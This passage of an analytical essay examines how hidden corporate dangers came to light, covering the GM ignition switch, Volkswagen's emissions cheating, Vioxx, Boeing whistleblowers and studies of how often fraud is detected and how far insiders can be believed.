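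Disclosure often came too late to protect anyone from the product. Merck withdrew Vioxx a year before the company's April 2001 analysis became public, and the FAA grounded the MAX seven months before Congress published the test. At GM, by contrast, an engineer fixed the switch in new cars almost eight years before the company warned the owners of the old ones.

### The General Motors ignition switch

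GM launched the Saturn Ion in 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004 as safe, affordable small cars for young buyers. A spring and plunger in the ignition switch held the key in the "Run" position. GM's specification required at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque to turn the key to "Accessory", roughly the twist from a 150-gram weight on the end of a 10-centimetre lever. The switch fell short of this in repeated tests in 2001 and early 2002. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge, wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and approved it anyway.

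The ignition switch had so little resistance that a driver's knee could knock the key out of position. The engine would then cut out, along with the power steering, the power brakes and the module that fires the airbags. GM admitted this in a 2015 agreement with prosecutors, which is attached to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) from the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York. By then GM had acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have stopped the airbags from working.

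People in different parts of GM knew different parts of the explanation. Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that engineers working on the stalls in 2004 and 2005 knew the key turned too easily but didn't realise that this disabled the airbags. Other employees had understood since 2001 that the airbag module lost power when the ignition was off. GM's lawyers had the files on individual crashes.

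The engineers saw stalling as an inconvenience, so they judged repairs by their cost. They rejected a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance argued that losing power steering and power brakes could be dangerous in itself, but was overruled.

In February 2005, GM sent dealers, but not consumers, a notice explaining that the engine could stall and that drivers should take unnecessary items off their key rings, according to Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*. That June, after journalists had experienced the problem, GM publicly acknowledged it but denied that it was a safety issue. When the company replaced the notice with a formal bulletin later that year, a senior manager kept the word "stall" out of it to avoid attracting the attention of the regulator, the National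 Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The bulletin offered a key insert to customers who complained, but only about 430 received one.

In April 2006 DeGiorgio authorised a longer plunger, which fixed the switch in new cars, but he kept the old part number. Anyone comparing a good switch with a bad one would have to take them apart to see the difference. The change appeared in GM's records and some other engineers knew about it, but the people who later investigated the airbags did not know about it.

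Outsiders connected the ignition switch to the airbag failures before GM did. In October 2006, two teenagers died in a Wisconsin crash when their Cobalt's airbags failed to deploy. A police officer who examined the car reported in February 2007 that the switch seemed to have been in Accessory, which prevented the airbags from deploying. Two months later, the Indiana University Transportation Research Center's *On-Site Air Bag Non-Deployment Investigation* (2007) gave the same explanation and cited GM's own bulletin about the key.

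NHTSA had commissioned the Indiana report but did not recognize its significance. A chronology by the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, shows that an earlier report for the agency, in February 2006, had also found a crashed Cobalt with its ignition in the Accessory position and its airbags undeployed. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* called the agency's repeated failure to identify the defect "inexcusable".

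A GM engineer had been keeping a list of Cobalt crashes in which the airbags failed, and by 2011 the company's lawyers were worried enough to call a meeting about it. In the spring of 2012, a group of engineers visited a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault. One of them noticed how easily a key turned, so they measured the force with a fish-weighing scale that a colleague bought at a local tackle shop. An engineer then searched GM's records, found the complaints and the 2005 bulletin, and connected the easily turned key to the airbag failures. More careful measurements in May confirmed that the key turned with less force than specified in most of the older cars, but not in cars built after some point in 2006. When asked what had changed, DeGiorgio said that nothing relevant had.

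The answer came from a lawsuit against GM by the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt in Georgia. Their lawyer hired an outside engineer, who X-rayed switches from two model years and saw that they were different. McSwain Engineering (2014) later gave Congress measurements of the plunger, which was 3.71 mm high in a 2006 Cobalt and 5.08 mm high in a 2008 one. The lawyer showed DeGiorgio the X-rays during sworn questioning in April 2013. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that GM's outside lawyers called the discovery a "bombshell".

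GM still did not recall the cars, and hired its own expert instead. In June 2013, while GM was waiting for the expert, a 23-year-old driver died in Quebec in a Cobalt whose key was in Accessory and whose airbag did not deploy. The expert confirmed the difference by July, and GM settled the Georgia case for $5 million in August. In October, the switch's supplier provided the paperwork for the 2006 change. GM recalled the first cars in February 2014.

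In 2011 a GM engineer explained to the company's lawyers why the airbags had failed in a fatal crash in Tennessee. Facing possible punitive damages, GM settled three months later, which kept the problem out of court. If the Georgia family had also settled before their lawyer's engineer looked inside the switches, GM's investigators might have stayed confused for longer.

Much of this story comes from a report that GM paid for. Valukas was chairman of Jenner & Block, the law firm that served as GM's outside counsel (Insurance Journal, 2014), and he later represented the company in its agreement with prosecutors. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) called the report a "corporate defense against criminal charges". But Valukas's team interviewed more than 230 people and collected over 41 million documents, and GM later admitted most of the same facts to prosecutors under an agreement that barred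 it from contradicting them. I would be most cautious about the conclusion that GM's top executives knew few details, because it suited the company best.

### When did GM know?

The prosecutors' case starts in the spring of 2012, but there are several other candidates. The time from each to the recall varies enormously:

- **July 2001 (over 12 years):** A GM report recorded that the plunger in the switch was too weak. According to the Center for Auto Safety, GM also had a safer, more expensive design before it that year.
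- **2004 (about 10 years):** The Center argues that reports of deaths and injuries reaching GM already revealed the danger.
- **February 2005 (9 years):** GM warned dealers that the engine could stall.
- **May 2009 (almost 5 years):** The supplier of the airbag module told GM that loss of power was one of two possible reasons why the airbags had failed in a fatal crash.
- **Spring 2012 (about 20 months):** GM's engineers linked the weak switch to the airbags.
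- **April 2013 (about 9 months):** The X-rays showed that someone had changed the part.

People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in experiments in the 1970s. Anyone reading the 2001 report today will see the first sign of 15 deaths, but its readers at the time saw a part that had missed its specification. The candidate dates in 2001 and 2005 mark when GM knew of a fault. The earliest evidence that GM knew the fault could kill people by disabling airbags is from 2012, when the same people knew about both the fault and its effect on the airbags.

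That is a generous way to judge a company, however, because one whose departments communicate poorly can claim that it knew nothing for years. The Cobalt's performance manager also did not need to know about airbags to see that a car without power steering might crash. The law has the same weakness as the reporting rules for chemicals and aircraft. A carmaker has five working days to report a safety defect to NHTSA, counted from when it decides the defect exists, and GM could postpone that decision by calling for more study. Congress had not made late reporting a crime in itself, so prosecutors had to charge GM with concealment and fraud.

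The start dates of the other cases are debatable too. Boeing made MCAS stronger more than three years after the MAX's 10-second test, so someone could reasonably date knowledge of the danger to 2016. Merck's lag would be longer if it began with the heart attacks in VIGOR, and shorter if it began in 2002, when Ross's reconstruction gives a fairly firm result. Volkswagen's start date is the least arguable, because engineers can't design software to recognise a test without knowing what the software is for.

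### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

Researchers discovered Volkswagen's emissions cheating by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could meet America's strict limits on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, all sold in the United States.

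Emissions tests normally involve running a car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. In the California Air Resources Board's laboratory, the Volkswagens met the standard. In 2013, the engineers also connected each car's exhaust pipe to a portable analyser on board and drove around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They took the Passat to Seattle and back too. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

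The BMW was important evidence because without it, Volkswagen could have blamed the portable equipment or argued that no diesel could match its laboratory results in real traffic. The university published its figures in May 2014 without accusing anyone of fraud.

Regulators took another 16 months to find out why the two Volkswagens polluted so much. Volkswagen told them that the cause was technical, and in December 2014 it began a recall to update the software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. The regulator and EPA then made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without an explanation.

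On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee told California officials that the cars treated their exhaust differently during a test. According to the facts Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 guilty plea, the employee did so against supervisors' instructions. The company formally confessed in early September, and EPA announced the violation on 18 September. Outsiders had found the excess emissions without an insider's help, but an insider helped explain them once regulators were pressing the company.

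According to the guilty plea, Volkswagen's engineers realised in 2006 that their new diesel engine could not meet the American emissions limits and still appeal to buyers. They designed software that recognised a test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. Some engineers objected that autumn. In November, a supervisor heard their objections, decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. In August 2015, as the company prepared to confess, employees deleted thousands of documents.

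Measuring exhaust gas could not have uncovered that meeting. In 2016, Britain's transport department tested 37 other diesel models and found that they also produced far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory, but it found no software like Volkswagen's in other makers' cars. Exhaust measurements alone could not show whether a company had cheated or had legally designed its cars to pass an easy test.

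Outsiders can learn a lot about how a product was designed. In 2017, Moritz Contag and other computer scientists published an analysis of engine software from Volkswagen cars. Using leaked technical documents, they found the code that checked whether the car was being tested. By then, Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests was already public.

### Testing the word "only"

In both car cases, outsiders could have known of the danger. They could have measured the Volkswagens' emissions from the day the first car went on sale. Anyone with two switches and an X-ray machine could have measured GM's altered plunger, and a police officer had inferred the link between the switch and the airbags six years before GM's investigators learned that the part had changed.

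Researchers could make these measurements because they could get the product, testing a single example was enough to reveal the fault, and they had something to compare it with (a published limit and a BMW for Volkswagen, a later switch for GM). Such tests don't help much with a drug that raises the rate of a common disease, which takes thousands of patients to detect, or with Facebook's ranking of posts, which can't be studied this way without the company's logs.

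For hidden safety information to come out, someone also has to look into the problem. The university's study began with the aim of praising diesels, and the Georgia lawyer was representing a client whose daughter had died. NHTSA had more data on Cobalts than the lawyer did, including a report that contained the explanation, but it failed to act.

Insiders and their records were still the only source for what people at the two companies had known and intended. The X-rays showed that GM's switch had changed, but they could not show who had ordered the change, that the part number had stayed the same on purpose, or that a manager had removed the word "stall" to avoid attention. These facts did little to make the cars safer, but they determined whether GM had made a mistake or committed a crime, and GM agreed to forfeit $900 million.

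### Who detects fraud, and how much nobody detects

The fraud study by Dyck and colleagues is still the closest thing to a count of these routes. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, kept those against large American companies, and removed the ones that looked frivolous, such as those that a court dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles on each of the remaining 216 cases to find out who first revealed the alleged fraud.

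About 30% came out through the companies themselves, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. In a 2009 draft of the study, this is how the rest divided among the most relevant groups:

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
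| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |

The result depends on a strict rule that credits whoever started the chain of events leading to disclosure. For the energy company Enron, the study credits the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, whom the public remembers as the whistleblower, because the newspaper started that chain before her warnings became public. Under the same rule, the university would get the credit in the Volkswagen case, not the employee who spoke up in August 2015. As the study acknowledges, the true share for employees may be higher than 17%, because the reporter gets the credit even if an employee secretly tipped them off.

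Law firms exposed just 3% of the frauds, whereas Kesselheim and Avorn found that litigation had revealed a great deal about drugs. One reason for the difference is that Kesselheim and Avorn counted any new information, not just the first alarm. Another is that since 1995, shareholders have needed evidence of fraud before they can demand a company's documents, while someone injured in a car crash can start with the wrecked car as evidence. Shareholders also usually sue after the share price has already fallen on bad news.

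Financial rewards appear to encourage more employees to come forward. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and an informant can receive 15–30% of what it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties significantly changed. Both findings cover only people who chose to speak, so they can't show how many others stayed silent because of the risks.

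A later study by the same economists tackles the frauds that nobody reveals. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. About a fifth of large listed companies had been Andersen's clients. After November 2001 they all needed new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers were searching them for the next Enron. The method compares frauds that had begun before then:

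1. Assume that Andersen's clients had been just as likely to commit fraud as other companies. Earlier research had found no difference in the quality of their audits.
2. Count how many of these frauds came to light among the former clients, and how many among other companies.
3. Divide the rate at the other companies by the rate at the former clients. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, the result is the share that normally gets caught.

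Suppose 100 in every 1,000 companies were committing fraud, and the search exposed all 100 among Andersen's former clients but only 33 among the others. The normal detection rate would be 33%. If the search had missed 20 of the frauds among Andersen's former clients and exposed only 80, the calculation would give 33 divided by 80, or 41%, which is too high. The method therefore tends to underestimate how much fraud stays hidden.

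The best estimate is that one-third of frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Different definitions of misconduct give figures from 29% to 52%. According to the study, about 10% of large listed companies are committing securities fraud in an average year. "Fraud" is a loose term here, because nearly all such cases settle before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive. The estimate also relies heavily on the first assumption, that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, a smaller share of fraud would go undetected.

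The data don't support the conclusion that companies also hide two dangers for every one that comes out. Fraud leaves more evidence for auditors and investors to find than a hidden danger does. It also usually involves someone who knows the truth, whereas GM's engineers believed in 2005 that stalling was harmless. On the other hand, safety problems are sometimes easier to discover than fraud, because a crash attracts investigators even without a tip.

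Safety research has no equivalent of Arthur Andersen's collapse, which suddenly put a fifth of an entire population of companies under suspicion for a reason unrelated to their own conduct. The road tests of diesels after the Volkswagen scandal come closest, but they covered only one pollutant in one industry.

### The cases missing from the table

All five cases in the table eventually came out, so readers can't use it to estimate how often companies conceal dangers or how long disclosure typically takes. A danger that a company documented in 2006 and has kept secret ever since can't be in the table, and the secrets kept longest are the most likely to be missing. Faults that an engineer reports and the company fixes within days are also likely to be missing, because they cause no scandal and usually leave no record that outsiders will read.

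Past disclosure cases leave out problems that were fixed soon after someone reported them, and there could be many of these. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied reports that employees made through internal hotlines at American companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies may have better hotlines, but it suggests that many problems are resolved before they become cases.

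An average delay can mislead because it leaves out unfinished cases. In November 2013, GM showed NHTSA a graph of its average time between identifying a safety issue and carrying out a recall, which had fallen from 160 days in 2008 to 84 days in 2012. The average covered only completed recalls, so it left out the ignition switch, which had been under formal investigation for about 800 days when GM presented the graph. GM's engineers had traced the airbag failures to the switch in the spring of 2012, but their managers had kept the problem out of the formal recall process for over a year.

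The famous cases are also unusual in their scale and legal setting. Four involved many deaths or a product used by millions of people, and all five fell under American law, which gives plaintiffs and congressional committees strong powers to demand documents. In a country with weaker powers, the same facts might have stayed hidden. Even the start dates depend on those powers, since "first documented" means the earliest document anyone has obtained, and Volkswagen employees had time to delete some.

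### Before the harm or after it

In these cases, the people who saw the danger early usually told their colleagues. Merck's statistician wrote an internal memorandum in 2001. Boeing's engineers asked about a single faulty sensor in 2015, three years before the first crash. At GM, the Cobalt's performance manager objected to leaving the switch unchanged months before the first fatal Cobalt crash that GM has acknowledged. Volkswagen's engineers objected two years before the cars went on sale in America. In July 2012, a lawyer who had just joined GM asked colleagues why they hadn't recalled the Cobalt. They said the engineers were working on it, and the lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could.

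Disclosures to outsiders came later. Ed Pierson wrote to a Boeing manager before the Lion Air crash but testified to Congress only after both 737 MAX crashes. Frances Haugen went to the authorities after hundreds of millions of people had been using Facebook's products for years. The Volkswagen employee spoke after the researchers had measured the cars' emissions. I know of no one at GM who reported the ignition switch defect to NHTSA or a newspaper before the recall.

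Early outside warnings may be more common than these cases suggest, because a warning that works prevents the accident that would have made the case famous. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that workers complained to regulators about hazards in their own workplaces more often when American states raised unemployment benefits, which makes losing a job less costly. Those workers are often protecting themselves, whereas an engineer at a carmaker who reported a defect would be risking a job to protect strangers, usually based on one piece of the evidence. The performance manager at GM knew that a stalled car was hard to steer, but had no way of knowing that somebody in another department had understood since 2001 what would happen to the airbags.

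## How far an insider's account can be believed

Most of the facts in the earlier cases came from company records that courts and committees had demanded. An insider who speaks before anyone has collected such records is asking for more trust. How much trust is warranted depends on the evidence the insider offers, and a single account often mixes strong and weak evidence.

On 18 November 2004, seven weeks after Merck withdrew Vioxx, David Graham told a Senate committee that the drug was a "profound regulatory failure". Graham was the associate director for science in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, offered four kinds of evidence:

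| Kind of evidence | Graham's example | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic record | An email in which the head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs suggested changing Graham's conclusions | The sender, the agency's archive, other copies |
| Testimony about an event | Managers threatened to stop Graham from presenting a study | Other people who were there, notes from the time |
| Inference from data | Vioxx caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths | Someone else's analysis, preferably of different data |
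| Judgement about the future | The FDA "as currently configured" could not protect the country from another Vioxx | Later events; until then, only the reasoning |

An insider can be right that a record is genuine but wrong about what it shows. Managers sometimes have good reasons to ask scientists to tone down their conclusions, so proof that the email was real would not prove that the FDA was censoring Graham. By Graham's account, though, the director argued that the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning about high doses. That reason concerns policy rather than an error in the study, which makes an innocent explanation less likely.

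Graham's prediction is the hardest to check, because Congress tightened the rules on drug trials in 2007 and so changed the system he had described before events could test what he said. Warnings by AI companies' employees about models that nobody has built yet have the same weakness.

### Graham's estimate of the harm from Vioxx

Graham had spent nearly three years studying heart attacks among members of the Californian health insurer Kaiser Permanente. The study covered 1.39 million patients, including 26,748 who took Vioxx and 40,405 who took its rival Celebrex, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths were 3.7 times as common on high doses of Vioxx as on Celebrex, and 1.5 times as common on low doses. Graham first estimated from this that Vioxx had contributed to 27,785 such cases in the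 United States between 1999 and 2003, according to PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004).

At the hearing Graham called that figure extremely conservative and gave the much higher range. He had replaced the Kaiser risks with those from two of Merck's own trials, VIGOR and APPROVe, the colon polyp trial that led Merck to withdraw the drug. An estimate of this kind works roughly like this:

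extra cases = years of use × normal yearly rate × (relative risk − 1)

Suppose patients take a drug for a combined million years, and 1% of such people normally have a heart attack each year. They would have 10,000 heart attacks without the drug. A relative risk of 1.5 adds 5,000, and a relative risk of 5, as in VIGOR, adds 40,000. The choice of relative risk can therefore change the estimate of extra heart attacks eightfold, even if the same number of people took the drug.

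Graham's colleagues had attacked the work before the hearing. He testified that one manager called the study "a scientific rumor" eight days before Merck withdrew Vioxx. At the hearing, Graham's FDA superior disputed the estimates, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. The Kaiser study did have the usual weakness of research on insurance records, since doctors may give a new drug to sicker patients. Merck's randomised trials avoid that problem, but VIGOR's estimate of a fivefold risk is based on only 24 heart attacks and on a comparison with naproxen instead of a placebo.

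Later evidence firmly supports Graham's claim that Vioxx causes heart attacks, but leaves the number it caused very uncertain. Nobody can count these cases directly, because a heart attack caused by Vioxx looks like any other, so they have to be estimated from the relative risk. In the pooled analysis that counted only heart attacks, the plausible range for that risk was 1.22 to 4.33, and the top of the range gives about fifteen times as many extra cases as the bottom. Correcting for that analysis's estimate of how far naproxen protects the heart would cut the extra cases implied by VIGOR by only about a sixth, so the long argument about naproxen matters less here than the small number of heart attacks recorded.

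In January 2005 the FDA told Graham he could publish, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published*. The Lancet, a British medical journal, then published an almost identical range. BioSpace's *Vioxx May Have Caused 140,000 Heart Attacks, FDA Scientist Says* describes the range as the Kaiser findings applied to the whole population, but Graham had told the Senate that it did not depend on the Kaiser data.

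The numbers also grew as people repeated them. HealthDay's *FDA, Drug Industry Under Fire on Safety* (2004) credited Graham with an estimate of up to 160,000 heart attacks and strokes, which his written testimony attributes to the cardiologist Eric Topol. Graham compared the harm to two to four airliners crashing every week for five years, and asked senators to ignore that most people survive a heart attack. He thought 30–40% of the victims had died, and counting only those deaths reduces the comparison to roughly one airliner a week.

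### What Forkner's messages meant

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, wrote to a colleague, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Other messages described software as "egregious" and "running rampant" in a simulator. The messages became public in 2019, after both crashes. At Forkner's trial, a Transportation Department official confirmed that they were authentic, Courthouse News reported, so the lawyers could concentrate on what the messages meant.

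Prosecutors took the messages as evidence that Forkner had just discovered that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. Stacey Klein, an FAA official who worked with Forkner, testified that he had told her MCAS would never activate in normal airline flying. On this reading, he learned in the simulator that his statement was no longer true and did not correct it. In *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, the Justice Department accused him of deceiving the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decided how much training pilots needed.

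Forkner's lawyers replied that he was complaining about a faulty simulator, not MCAS, according to the Star-Telegram. They also argued that colleagues had kept the change to MCAS from him and were using him as a scapegoat. In Gerger Hennessy Martin's slides, *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), they added that the FAA already knew of the change. The agency's flight-test staff knew, but its Aircraft Evaluation Group did not.

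The word "unknowingly" helps both sides. Someone who unknowingly repeats a false statement has not lied, but may have a duty to correct it after realising that it was false, and prosecutors said Forkner had failed to do so. To choose between the readings, a juror would want to know how the simulator was behaving that day, what the colleague understood and what Forkner did next. A juror could not learn all this from the messages alone, and Forkner did not testify, as was his right.

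Koenig reported in *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA* that the jury took less than two hours to acquit him on four counts of wire fraud. Prosecutors had failed to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The verdict does not establish that the defence's interpretation was correct, and a reader needs a much lower standard of proof to decide which interpretation is likelier.

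Boeing admitted in its 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two employees had misled the FAA. This is weak corroboration, because the company was avoiding a prosecution and blaming two employees suited it better than blaming its leaders.

### Salehpour and the gaps in the 787

Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, took concerns about the 787 to the FAA in January 2024 and to the public in April. He warned that production shortcuts could eventually make the fuselage fall apart in mid-flight (Rose, 2024, *FAA investigates fresh concerns from Boeing whistleblower about the 787*).

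Boeing makes the 787's fuselage in large carbon-composite sections. To join two of them, mechanics tighten temporary fasteners through a splice plate that runs around the inside of the join. The force closes most of the gaps between the plate and the skin. Mechanics are supposed to fill any remaining gap wider than 0.005 inches, about the thickness of two sheets of paper, with a thin spacer called a shim. Salehpour claimed that they pulled the sections together too hard and left out shims, which could damage the composite around the fasteners.

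The gaps were already known outside Boeing. In June 2020 the FAA had written to the company about "multiple airframe unsafe conditions" at such joins, and Boeing largely stopped deliveries for 22 months while it inspected and reworked aircraft. In 2024 the dispute was over whether Boeing had solved the problem and how dangerous it was.

Salehpour and Boeing both relied on the company's inspection of 26 aircraft. Salehpour said that at two of the main joins, "98.7% of the time, the gaps exceeding 5 thou are not shimmed", nearly 8,000 gaps in all. Steve Chisholm, a chief engineer at Boeing, told reporters that the result was "exactly opposite" and that close to 99% of the measurements met the limit, according to The Chronicle. As in the dispute over Facebook's figure for girls' body image, the percentages were shares of different totals: Salehpour's of the oversized gaps, and Chisholm's of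 all the places Boeing measured. Fortune (2024) reported the 98.7% differently again, as the share of aircraft that had oversized gaps.

The different totals do not fully explain why the figures disagree. Boeing said it measured about 2,000 fastener holes at each of five joins, or about 260,000 holes on 26 aircraft. The 1% outside Boeing's 99% would be about 2,600, far fewer than the nearly 8,000 gaps that Salehpour counted at only two joins. Perhaps Boeing and Salehpour measured at different stages. According to another article in Fortune (2024), Boeing's engineers described the 99% as the result after the fasteners had pulled the parts together. If so, the figure is not evidence against the complaint that mechanics pulled too hard.

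Boeing's tests address the danger more directly. The company put an early 787 that had these gaps through 165,000 simulated flights without finding structural damage. Its engineers also broke part of a fuselage with a swinging 300-pound weight and then loaded it 40,000 times, and the damage did not spread.

John Hart-Smith, a retired Boeing engineer and expert on composite structures, made the best independent check. Boeing's managers had sidelined him for opposing the 787's fuselage design, so he had little reason to flatter them. At the request of The Seattle Times, he examined the measurements Salehpour had used, as Gates describes in *Ex-Boeing engineer, sidelined after a 787 critique, defends troubled plane*. Hart-Smith calculated that the first barely detectable damage would appear when closing a gap stretched the skin by 0.1%, which would require a gap of about 0.11 inches. The largest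 gap in Boeing's sample was 0.035 inches.

Salehpour pointed to a gap of 0.09 inches in a 2013 test. Boeing said it had created the gap deliberately, and Salehpour replied that nothing in the documents indicated that. Even 0.09 inches is slightly below Hart-Smith's threshold. Hart-Smith did not have all of Boeing's internal data, however, and Salehpour's lawyers said current Boeing engineers had confirmed the problem, though none had done so publicly. Hart-Smith believed Salehpour's account of retaliation but rejected his conclusion about safety.

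The FAA may already have finished its report on Salehpour's claims. His lawyer, Debra Katz, wrote that an FAA investigator told her in December 2024 that it was finished, and that she understood from his comments that the FAA had substantiated many of the concerns. Six months later the agency had still not published the report, according to AirlineGeeks' *Lawyer Calls on FAA to Release Report on Boeing 787*. This is one side's account of the conversation, and the investigator could not go into specifics.

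In August 2026 the FAA ordered repeated inspections of certain 787s because gaps may have exceeded the limits and "high pull up forces" may cause fatigue cracks. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026) covers 17 aircraft registered in the United States and concerns the joint between the wing and the body, whereas Salehpour's very similar warning was about the joins between fuselage sections. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA acted after an investigation by Boeing, which said that it had corrected the cause in production and that the fleet could keep flying. The order makes it more plausible that forcing 787 parts together can be dangerous, but it does not confirm that the fuselage joins are dangerous.

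Other findings about Boeing are even less relevant to Salehpour's specific claim. An FAA audit covering the 737 MAX in early 2024 made 97 allegations of noncompliance against the company. *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024) called several of the findings consistent with what whistleblowers had told the subcommittee. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing all its own certificates for finished aircraft, after eight months in which FAA inspectors and Boeing's staff had found comparable production problems (FAA, 2026). Neither finding can establish how much force the mechanics used on a 787. On the evidence so far, Salehpour was right that Boeing had left oversized gaps unfilled, but Boeing has the better argument about whether those gaps endanger the aircraft.

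### When motive matters

Companies often respond to a disclosure by asking why the insider made it. Gates writes in *Whistleblower report* that when the engineer Martin Bickeboeller raised concerns about the 787's suppliers, Boeing's investigators asked whether he had invented the concerns to get a trip to Europe. The FAA substantiated the concerns in 2016, which made that question irrelevant.

An insider may want a financial reward, revenge on a manager or a stronger position in a lawsuit. Salehpour filed a retaliation complaint in 2024 after Boeing moved him to another programme. But a grievance may result from the warning rather than cause it, so it helps to know which came first. An email written before the quarrel is better evidence than testimony given after it.

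Strong beliefs can bias even someone who has nothing to gain. By 2004 Graham had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs, which a critic could take as a sign of hostility to drugs in general. Ten of them had been taken off the market. That record is impressive, but Graham's own campaigns had helped to remove several of the drugs, so it is not fully independent evidence of good judgement. Speaking up was also risky for him. California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* reports that he consulted a group that helps whistleblowers. The danger to his job makes it less likely that he was lying, but he could still have sincerely chosen the wrong relative risk.

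An insider's motive matters much less once others can check the claim. Hart-Smith could calculate how far a gap would stretch the skin without knowing why Salehpour had come forward. Motive matters most when a claim rests on one person's memory of a private conversation. It also matters for records, because someone with a grudge can hand over ten genuine emails and leave out the one that explains them. Companies can also leave things out, as Boeing's lawyers did when they quoted half of the 2013 record about MCAS. Companies have motives too. Boeing expected to spend $6.3 billion inspecting and reworking gaps in undelivered 787s, and would have had to spend far more if the aircraft already in service had needed the same work.

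### Do rewards attract bad tips?

The SEC pays people whose information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. They receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. A false tip should therefore earn nothing, but it takes little effort to send, and the agency's staff still have to read it.

The fraud study by Dyck and colleagues linked rewards to more disclosures by employees, but it cannot show whether rewards also attract false accusations, because the economists had removed lawsuits that looked frivolous. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested this more directly in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*. They studied suits under the False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the US government, and used court decisions that made rewards easier or harder to win. Stronger incentives led to more suits. The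 government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the extra suits had mostly been worthless, those shares should have fallen. But bringing these suits takes a lawyer and some money, so the result may not apply to tips that anyone can send through a website.

Stubben and Welch found, encouragingly, that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits, which suggests that a large number of complaints can be a sign of a company that listens. Their records came from a firm that runs hotlines for other companies, and these reports normally earn no reward. But they compared numbers of reports, and a company with more reports could have fewer lawsuits even if many of the reports were mistaken. Hotlines also receive complaints about everything from expenses to harassment, so the link may be weaker for dangerous products.

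### Why the success rate is not a truth rate

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Two people sent about 12,000 of them. Excluding their tips would nearly double any success rate calculated from the total.

The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025, down from over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024). The average award fell from about $5.4 million to $1.3 million. Awards depend on the size of the penalties and often come years after the tip, so the decline does not mean that the tips got worse. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the SEC denied all 24 claims for awards, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* by Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy site. Wang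 (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, reported that by August 2026 total payments were slightly ahead of the previous year's, but the average award was at a record low.

The 0.2% figure (48 divided by 27,000) doesn't measure the share of tips that were true, because the SEC denies awards for accurate information if its staff did not use it or if the person provided it only after the agency asked. In 2025, one whistleblower identified key witnesses and documents and saved the staff a lot of time, but received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money.

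The FAA's figures are closer to the cases here. Malone reports in *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers* that the agency had received 728 complaints about aircraft safety since 2020 and found violations in 8.5% of them. It dismissed nearly four in ten before establishing the facts, sometimes because the complaint contained too little information or repeated one already under investigation. It found violations in about 14% of the rest.

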